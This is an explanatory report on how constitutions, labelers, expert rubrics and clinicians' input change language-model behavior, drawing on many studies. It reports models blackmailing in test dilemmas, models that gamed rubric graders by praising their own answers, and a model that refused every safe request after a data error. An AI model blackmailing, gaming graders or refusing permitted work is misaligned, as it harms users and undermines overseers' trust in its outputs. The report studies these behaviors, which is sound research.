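A third set of examples worked as well with far less data. In these, a user faced the dilemma and asked Claude for advice. Claude drafted a reply, then rewrote it while consulting the relevant section of its constitution. Training on the rewritten replies reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers skipped the rewriting step. This is close to a test of the constitution's text, but rewriting may improve a reply whatever Claude consults, and Claude had already been told to follow the constitution when it wrote the first draft.

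Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios and the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, so this research is more closely connected to a commercial product than most. However, the experiments used smaller or older models, and Anthropic improved other parts of its training in the same period.

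Kutasov and colleagues concluded that a model should learn why a rule exists as well as what it requires. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a version of that idea on gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game a test, favor America and prefer six particular cheeses. The first gave no reasons, the second told the model to follow the rules because they were in its constitution, and the third derived the four rules other than favoring America from American interests.

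The cheese rule tested whether the training had worked. After training, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses, and American companies over foreign ones, which it had rarely done before. A constitution can thus give a model a preference that nobody would otherwise expect, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

The reasons mattered much less than the rules. When asked to explain a choice, the models gave different reasons, in line with their constitutions, but they did about equally well on tests of honesty, harmful behavior and ability. They remained similar after further training that rewarded breaking the rules. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect. They contrast their result with a study by Li and colleagues, also from 2026, in which explaining the values behind the rules made a model less likely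 to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

Differences in the kind of reason given may explain part of the disagreement. Under the third constitution, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on foreigners trusting its products, which is a weak reason not to hurt people. Anthropic's examples weighed the options in a particular dilemma. A policy writer has some reason to spend a week on explanations, but that time should probably go into worked cases rather than a preamble.

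Researchers also disagree about how long the effects of document training last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the approach on the company's own models. According to a summary in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), the effects tended to fade as the models learned to reason, and there was no clear improvement on more realistic tests. In their own experiments, a small amount of conflicting training data erased the effects, as Khursheed and colleagues report.

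In related tests on OpenAI models, extra documents about badly behaved AI in most settings improved the models' conduct as much as documents about well-behaved AI did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the subject familiar, and the exact content of the text may matter less than its writers hope.

Reinforcement learning may have more lasting effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and the models improved on dozens of benchmarks. When the researchers later trained one of these models to give bad health advice, its health answers got worse, but its other behavior deteriorated much less than that of a model without the earlier training. They caution that the second model had also received much less reinforcement learning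 in general, and that general reinforcement learning might have produced the same resistance.

### A constitution from the public

None of these experiments compared the work of different kinds of authors. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) came closer. Researchers at Anthropic and an outside organization, the Collective Intelligence Project, trained one model on Anthropic's constitution and another on rules from members of the public. They used the same data, settings and random seeds for both, so the only difference was the text of the rules.

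The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, and who had at least heard of generative AI. On Polis, an online tool where people propose statements and vote on each other's, the participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and demands that training couldn't meet, such as one for the AI to report illegal activity. That left 275 statements.

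To choose among these, the researchers sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, estimated how likely a member of each group was to agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. This method favors statements that both groups like over those that a large majority imposes on a minority. The researchers set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's.

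About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than bad. Anthropic's version drew on sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and trust and safety best practices.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
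| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |
| Helpfulness rating by users (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |

Bias based on disability fell by a comparatively large amount, which fits the public's emphasis on access. The two models' helpfulness ratings were too close to separate. On a similar rating for harm, the models scored 0 and 22, and the difference was barely significant. Huang and colleagues label this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

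The model trained on the public's constitution reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably as a result of the principles on impartiality. But it was more forthcoming on factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence that the landing happened, while the other model refused to answer.

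Because only the text differed, this is some of the best evidence that changing the rules changes a model. It is less clear which features of the text were responsible. Anthropic's constitution repeated ideas, using the word "harmless" six times, while the researchers had merged repeated ideas in the public's version. Some of the differences in behavior could therefore come from the editing rather than the public's values. The researchers also reworded every statement as an instruction to choose one response over another, and they trained only one model on each text.

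The result is mildly discouraging about the influence of professionals. A constitution that drew on trust and safety practice produced a model that was no more capable or helpful than one trained on the edited opinions of ordinary people, and more biased on every dimension tested. But Anthropic's researchers assembled that constitution from existing sources, and a policy writer with months to work on it might have done better.

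### Who writes the rules, and how well

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on rules drafted by a professional policy writer and another on a researcher's rules for the same subject. The closest thing to a large comparison of authors comes from robotics. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared 339 constitutions on a test of whether a model can tell desirable conduct from undesirable. People wrote some of the constitutions, and models wrote others or amended the human drafts. All the tests used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which apparently received the rules as instructions rather than through training.

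Longer constitutions tended to score higher, and automatic amendment or merging could raise the score further. Amending and merging may simply have added length, so it is hard to tell whether better drafting or more text raised the scores. Without a constitution, the model averaged 51%, about what it would get by guessing, but it also had to answer a vaguer question. The results suggest that a human draft isn't necessarily the best one, at least for this task. They don't show how a safety engineer's draft would compare with a novice's.

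Two sets of rules can also differ greatly and still get nearly the same score. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), researchers had two models each infer a constitution from the same record of people's choices between chatbot answers. DeepSeek's version emphasized understanding the user's concern and the relationships involved, while GPT-4o-mini's focused more on managing the conversation, for example by inviting the user to say more. When a model used each constitution to predict choices it had not seen, it was right 65.7% of the time with DeepSeek's and 66.0% with GPT-4o-mini's. An experiment that compared a clinician's rules with an engineer's on a single overall score could likewise miss a large difference in how the model talks to people.

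Changing the rules also affects some behaviors more than others. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models under four constitutions on questions of medical ethics. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, started near the top of the scale and barely changed. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice started lower and changed the most. Medical experts who write a model's rules might therefore have more influence on whether it respects a patient's refusal of treatment than on whether it tries to act for the patient's good.

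According to *C3AI* (2025), Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make a model relatively harmless, but that specific principles gave finer control. Vague rules also make scoring less reliable. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to match their own stated rules, gives the example "I aim to be a good and respectful model," on which graders might disagree.

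Some written rules are now extremely detailed. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a guide to harassment that runs to more than 300 lines. Each rule settles a borderline case that would otherwise be undecided. The guide is much closer to a trust and safety taxonomy than to the 16 principles of 2022, and trust and safety staff have been finding such cases for years.

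The clearest example of bad drafting changing a model was an accident. While preparing their comparison, Mu and colleagues told annotators to collect varied replies to each request but didn't specify how many replies to safe requests should be refusals. Only a third of the data for safe requests included a refusal as an example of a bad reply. After training, the model refused every safe request in the test set, although the safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers found the problem only after training. They added refusals from a list of about 50 to the data as examples of bad replies and retrained the model. The retrained model is the one in their comparison that still refused 15% of safe requests.

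## Experiments that change who labels and grades

A written rule changes a model only through judgments about particular answers. Researchers have varied who makes those judgments, comparing women with men, doctors with ordinary users, and people with another AI model. Most of these experiments use small models that anyone can download. In these experiments, the choice of labelers affects the trained model, though often less than engineers' decisions about how to combine and apply the labels.

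### From choices to a reward

In the standard method, an annotator sees two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. Engineers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r, so that the scores predict people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. If the share of annotators who prefer A is known, the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of that share to the share who prefer B.

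Nothing in the formula depends on who made the choice. Suppose that answer A is a blunt warning about mixing two drugs, and that 90% of experts but only 40% of general annotators prefer it to a gentler answer B. If experts supply 10% of the labels, the share preferring A is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.45

The reward gap is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20, so training favors B. Labels from experts alone would have given a gap of about 2.20 in favor of A. The two answers would earn equal rewards if experts supplied 20% of the labels, because 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. A company that can't afford more experts could also make the rewards equal by counting each expert label 2.25 times.

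That only works if the company knows which labels came from experts. Most pipelines take a majority vote before training and discard the annotators' identities, according to *REALM* (2026), which proposes a way to weight annotators by expertise. In the example, voting slightly reduces the experts' influence. If three annotators drawn at random from the pool vote on each pair, A wins only 42.5% of the time.

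### OpenAI's forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's forerunner, through the freelance site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. A screening test selected people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful answers. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. They agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

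The labelers' rankings had a large effect. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (adjustable numbers).

People who train a model may just be teaching it their own quirks. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and Scale AI's labelers picked the same answer 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, when guessing would have given 25%. The paper warns that testing a model with the people who trained it shows only that the model learned to satisfy them.

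Ouyang and colleagues therefore brought in a separate group of labelers who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in those four groups with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of labelers in the fifth with 69.6% accuracy.

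A loss of less than three points suggests that replacing one contractor with another would have made little difference. It is weaker evidence about replacing contractors with doctors or people from elsewhere, because both groups of contractors came from the same vendors. About half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method matched the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and researchers, rather than to "human values" in general.

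Anthropic's early researchers, by contrast, did little filtering for agreement and chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, hoping to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd." *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that such choices depend on the annotators' role. An annotator who disagrees has made a mistake if the role is to extend the company's own judgment to more cases, but the disagreement is worth keeping if annotators' judgments are evidence about what makes an answer good.

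### Women and men, liberals and conservatives

To compare groups of labelers, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings to detailed profiles of 1,500 people, including samples that match the populations of the UK and the US. It focuses on controversial subjects, and participants received no guidelines on what a good answer was. Such ratings show where people differ, but they don't show how a model trained on one group's views would behave.

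For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, each of whom rated five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were unpleasant. Men rated them 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

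The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They also varied the rating scale and how they handled disagreements about an answer. A grader scored the trained models' answers, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

| What varied | Comparison | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Politics of labelers | Liberal or conservative | 0.049 more emotionally aware with liberals |
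| Ethnicity of labelers | White or Black | 0.046 more emotionally aware with white labelers |
| Gender of labelers | Women or men | 0.035 less toxic with women |
| Rating scale | Five points or two | 0.044 less toxic with five |
| Disagreement | Keep all ratings or take a majority vote | 0.084 less toxic with all ratings |
| Disagreement | Keep all ratings or only unanimous ones | 0.203 less toxic with all ratings |

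The differences between groups were three to five percentage points. They were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models, but limited to the trait that was rated. For example, training on women's ratings of toxicity had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

The loss from taking a majority vote was more than twice the loss from switching from women's ratings to men's. Having less data may explain part of this. Participants disagreed about 85% of the answers, so a dataset with only the unanimous ratings must have been far smaller than one with all of them. Still, a company could recruit a carefully balanced group of labelers and then lose much of the benefit in a processing step that none of the labelers knows about.

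How much groups differ also depends on the subject. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the better of two actions in a range of scenarios, and their tendencies were consistent across nationality, age and gender. Ali and colleagues' prompts were about gender, a subject on which one would expect women and men to differ more.

### What doctors prefer

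Labelers also differ in professional training, which matters because an expert may know that an appealing answer is wrong. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,034 medical questions from public datasets in which people had already chosen between two chatbot answers. Three physicians then judged each pair independently. Their choices matched the original ones only 60 to 64% of the time, where chance would give about 50%.

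The physicians also disagreed with each other. All three made the same choice on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. Physicians therefore disagreed with users only about six to ten percentage points more often than they disagreed with each other. That difference is much less dramatic than the drug example above, although the average could hide a smaller set of questions on which nearly all doctors reject the popular answer.

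The obvious next experiment is to train one copy of a model on the physicians' choices and another on the users' choices for the same pairs, but nobody seems to have published one. Lyu and colleagues instead used the physicians' choices as a starting point for rubrics, and most recent research on expert labels has used them in the same way.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known set of expert-written rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, most of which a model had generated. A typical conversation has 11 criteria. Andrea Vallone, the Model Policy founder, co-authored HealthBench.

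*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points. Suppose a user describes sudden chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for asking about other symptoms, and −4 for recommending a dose of a prescription drug. An answer that urges emergency care and recommends a dose gets 5 − 4 = 1 point out of a possible 8, or 12.5%.

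OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model grades the answers. To check its grading, OpenAI had physicians apply 34 widely used criteria to model answers and released their 60,896 judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, but that was only 55 to 75% of the time, depending on the type of criterion.

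The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades and the choice of criterion 15.8%, while most of the rest depended on the particular case. The odds that physicians disagreed more than doubled when a conversation lacked information that the user could have supplied, but real medical uncertainty made no difference to them. A company that wants more consistent grades should therefore probably improve its test conversations before it looks for better doctors, and an expert who writes criteria is likely to have more influence than one who applies them.

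Scores have risen quickly. In OpenAI's tests in 2025, GPT-4o scored 32.0% and the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 67.2%. On a harder subset, they scored 0.0% and 46.2%. The physicians defined what counted as a gain, but the gain itself can't be credited to them because OpenAI improved its models in many other ways between the two.

In April 2026 OpenAI followed with a harder test based on conversations that physicians wrote while using ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of the product for medical work. At least three physicians reviewed every example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review of the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported these scores at its launch:

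| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

All the companies have since released newer models. The 11-point difference between the top two rows, which use the same model, may come from the clinical product or from how OpenAI built the test. According to the abstract of *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI picked examples that were difficult for its own models, which makes comparisons with other companies' models harder to interpret.

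Other researchers have adapted the idea in ClinConsensus, which covers 2,500 Chinese cases with 30 criteria each. In HealthBench, an answer's strong points can make up for its weak ones, whereas ClinConsensus requires the answer to satisfy enough of the criteria together. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the HealthBench criteria, which physicians recruited by OpenAI supplied to test its own models, to grade 3,474 of the AI Overviews that its competitor Google displays above search results.

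### The same criteria as a reward

A rubric used to grade a finished model can also be used to grade one in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and kept 1,000 others for testing. The copies differed in the source of their training signal.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
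|---|---|
| Experts' answers, which the model imitated | 20.4% |
| A grader's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same kind of rating, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

A model trained on rubrics written by physicians scored nearly three points higher than one trained on rubrics that a model wrote unaided. The advantage disappeared when the model writing the rubrics could see a good answer to each question. Expert knowledge still seems to have helped, but the experts didn't have to write the criteria themselves. The test used physicians' criteria from the same benchmark, which should, if anything, have favored the model trained on physicians' rubrics.

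Lyu and colleagues also found limited benefit from imitation. When they fine-tuned a model on answers written to satisfy HealthBench's rubrics, its score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the questions it had trained on, with no lasting improvement on new ones. A clinician may therefore change a model more by spending a day listing what a good reply must contain than by spending it writing ideal replies.

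Lyu and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 draft a rubric for each of their 7,034 questions, one physician correct it, and a second check the corrections. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about $2.16 a question. A small model trained on the results improved from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard part of HealthBench, slightly above the 20.8% scored by GPT-5.1 Instant, a commercial OpenAI model.

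Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Health-SCORE*, grouped thousands of physicians' criteria from HealthBench by meaning and, with help from domain experts, reduced them to 29 general principles, such as staying faithful to the patient's lab results. For each new question, a model selects the principles that apply. Models trained with these principles performed nearly as well as models trained on physicians' criteria for each conversation, at far lower cost. A few experts can thus influence answers to questions they have never seen.

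### Effects outside the rubric

A model trained on physicians' criteria would be expected to score higher on them. It is more important to know whether its behavior also changes elsewhere, and whether it changes for the better.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) tested this with two sets of human-written rubrics. General annotators wrote the set for everyday questions, and experts wrote the set for physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics questions. The researchers compared both sets with rubrics that an OpenAI model wrote for the same questions. The human-written rubrics led to better results on seven of nine measures. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells human labeling, so they had a commercial interest in that result. The five measures below come from public tests unrelated to the rubrics. The first three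 rows are for models trained on everyday questions, and the last two are for models trained on scientific ones.

| Test | Before training | AI-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 30.0 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 50.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.2 |
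| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

The large gain on AlpacaEval disappears after correcting for length. The human-written rubrics changed the model's behavior outside the rubric, but much of that change was probably longer answers, which AI judges tend to score higher. On the science test, the experts' rubrics did no better than the AI-written ones.

One reason to expect longer answers is that most criteria reward an answer for including something, and few penalize it for adding too much. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific rubrics from a public collection, then had strong AI judges compare the models with their untrained versions. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more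 complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The problem may be milder with the HealthBench physicians' rubrics, which the study didn't use, because they also penalize some content.

The choice of grader had a large effect too. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often three stronger judges unanimously rejected a model's success on criteria it had just learned to satisfy. With a cheap grader, the share rejected in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better, more expensive one, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the cheap grader reached its best HealthBench score partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while its training reward kept rising.

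In about a third of the errors, a criterion required two things and the grader gave credit when the answer met only one. In others, it credited a point that the answer had only implied. *MetaRubric* (2026) also found that graders often still gave credit for a criterion after researchers had deleted the required information from the answer. An expert can avoid some of these errors by putting one requirement in each criterion, as Rezaei and colleagues' annotators had to do. But a doctor who writes an excellent rubric may never learn that the grader an engineer chose misreads it.

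Models also learn ways to score well that nobody thought to forbid. Rezaei and colleagues cite a case in which a model learned to praise its own answers, for instance by saying that the advice to follow was highly relevant, and the grader gave it credit for this. They had an AI model compare answers during training and add grading criteria as new habits appeared. These additions raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval score from 46.4 to 55.0 and the length-corrected score from 28.0 to about 30 or 31, so at least some of the improvement did not come from longer answers.

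### What AI feedback can replace

Anthropic's constitutional training replaced human labels for harmlessness in 2022, and AI graders now apply most rubrics. AI is starting to take over writing the rubrics too. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained models on AI-written rubrics for ordinary conversations, and the models then did better on the hard part of HealthBench, although no physician had contributed to the rubrics. This result challenges the idea that medical behavior has to come from medical experts.

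*RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written by unaided models bear only a weak to moderate resemblance to experts', and that the resemblance improved when the model could consult human-written rubrics for similar questions. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no human labels. It drafts several rubrics, tests them on sample answers, and removes or adds criteria. The resulting rubrics produced scores 9% closer to those from experts' rubrics than the best competing method's did. A small model trained on them also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on the strongest competitor's rubrics.

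Both studies judge AI-written rubrics by how closely they match rubrics written by experts, so experts still have to write the rubrics used for comparison. The studies also can't show whether an AI-written rubric is better than a doctor's, because they count any difference from the doctor's version against the AI's.

AI labels are least dependable where people disagree. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four tasks. The models matched people less well on texts that people found ambiguous or contentious, but they didn't consistently side with one demographic group. According to *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), telling a model which group's view to take helps with some groups and hurts with others, so it isn't a reliable solution.

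Many cheap labels can also outweigh a few expensive ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) explains that AI feedback biases training whenever the AI's preferences differ from people's. Suppose that in the drug example a company pays for 1,000 expert labels and adds 9,000 from a model that shares the general annotators' preference for gentle answers. The share preferring the blunt warning is again 45%. With 99,000 AI labels it falls to 40.5%, so collecting more data makes the result worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses a smaller set of trusted human choices to guide the AI's labeling instead of simply pooling the two kinds of label, so each human judgment influences many others.

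## Measurements before and after clinicians' work on ChatGPT

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant. In the months before, more than 170 clinicians had helped OpenAI work out how the model should respond to people in distress. Outside such experiments, this is the fullest public case of expert advice tied to a change in a widely used product. OpenAI's measurements, published on October 27, show large improvements, but it is much harder to tell how much the clinicians contributed.

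### What the clinicians did

The clinicians were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, whose members have practiced in 60 countries. OpenAI doesn't say how many wrote ideal responses, how many analyzed or rated the models' responses, and how many only gave general advice, so the total could include people who wrote hundreds of responses and people who gave an opinion once.

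OpenAI describes its process in five steps:

1. Staff map out the ways a conversation could cause harm.
2. They begin to measure the problem, using tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Outside mental health and safety experts review the company's definitions and policies.
4. OpenAI retrains the model and changes the product.
5. It measures again and makes further changes where needed.

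The list mentions experts only in the third step, after OpenAI has defined the problem. For example, OpenAI decided to start with psychosis and mania, and the clinicians it consulted endorsed that choice. Their work could also enter in the fourth step, where engineers can train on ideal responses, and in the fifth, where clinicians can rate the results. Throughout the process, OpenAI develops taxonomies of sensitive conversations and uses them to teach and check the model.

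OpenAI also revised the Model Spec to make some existing goals more explicit. ChatGPT should support users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress, and pay attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. In one published example, a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The new model acknowledges that the user is frightened, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests a grounding exercise that starts with naming five visible things. It then asks whether the user feels able to talk to a professional or a friend.

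### Three measurements of the same update

OpenAI measured the change using real conversations, clinicians' ratings and automated tests. The last row of the table shows the automated scores as a reduction in failures so they can be compared with the other results.

| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in non-compliant responses in real conversations (estimated) | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
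| Reduction in undesired responses, as rated by clinicians | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
| Compliance in automated tests | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Reduction in automated test failures | 89% | 61% | 94% |

For psychosis and mania, the failure rate in the automated test fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. Clinicians found a reduction less than half as large.

Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other measurements compared it with the August 15 version of GPT-5. An older baseline would normally make the improvement look larger, but the clinicians found the smallest improvements. The choice of baseline could explain this only if the August version of GPT-5 handled these conversations worse than GPT-4o did.

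*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), an independent study, suggests that ChatGPT replies less appropriately to psychotic messages than to ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might plausibly send, and matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and structure. They sent all of them to three versions of ChatGPT on August 28 and 29, 2025, and blinded clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. The odds of a worse rating were about 14 times higher for psychotic messages than for ordinary ones with GPT-4o, about 9 times higher with GPT-5, and 43 times higher with the free version. When the two main raters disagreed, the researchers rounded the middle score in ChatGPT's favor, according to the study's dataset.

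The estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-4o are so uncertain that their ranges largely overlap. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University psychiatrist and co-author, told The Washington Times (2026) that the team found no statistically meaningful difference between the two models. The study describes ChatGPT before the October update, although it appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* almost six months after it, in March 2026. The researchers acknowledged that newer versions had since come out, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

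OpenAI built its automated tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so 27% compliance doesn't mean that ChatGPT usually failed people with psychosis. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the test conversations are typically very long and include bad replies by earlier models. A test built around one model's weaknesses also favors almost any successor, because the successor may have different weaknesses.

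The estimates from real conversations avoid this problem, but the relevant conversations are rare and hard to identify accurately. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would flag about 1,000 harmless messages, so more than 90% of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find enough of the relevant conversations. The measured failure rate could therefore change because OpenAI flagged different conversations, even if the model stayed the same.

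With 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, even rare conversations involve many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated from OpenAI's estimates that about 560,000 people a week might show signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million might show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the October automated scores, which language models assigned. The automated scores also changed when OpenAI published new results for the same two models in November.

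| Test | August model, October report | October model, October report | August model, November report | October model, November report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% | 25.1% | 94.4% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% | 68.8% | 98.6% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 85.8% | 94.3% |

The improvement on mental health (delusions, psychosis and mania) was nearly the same in both reports. On emotional reliance, the August model's score rose by 18 points, which made the improvement look smaller. The test of suicidal intent no longer showed an improvement. OpenAI had warned that the tests might change, and small differences between its reports probably mean little.

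### How far the clinicians agreed

Some of the 71 to 77% agreement between clinicians who rated the same responses would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, can mean moderate agreement or little agreement beyond chance, depending on how often clinicians judge responses undesirable. If each clinician judges half of the responses undesirable, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.48. If each judges a fifth undesirable, chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.19.

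OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" but doesn't publish a kappa. On a common scale, "fair" means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. If OpenAI used that scale, the clinicians probably judged either a fifth to a third of the responses undesirable, or two thirds to four fifths.

Agreement between graders also depends on what they are judging. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of research assistants grade ChatGPT's replies in simulated conversations. The kappa was 0.73 for whether a reply referred the user to outside help, 0.48 for whether it reinforced a delusion, and 0.13 for whether it gave harmful advice. These graders were undergraduates, but clinicians may well also find it easier to agree on what counts as a referral than on what counts as harm.

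Disagreement among the clinicians might explain why they found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. If every disagreement is a random mistake, a 74% agreement rate between two clinicians implies that each misjudges about 15% of responses. If 50% of GPT-4o's responses and 20% of the new model's are really undesirable, the true reduction is 60%. But clinicians with that error rate would report 50% and 29%, a reduction of only 42%.

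Some of the disagreement surely reflects different views of good care rather than mistakes, so more careful rating wouldn't resolve it. For example, one psychiatrist may want the model to challenge a delusion immediately, while another may want it to build trust first.

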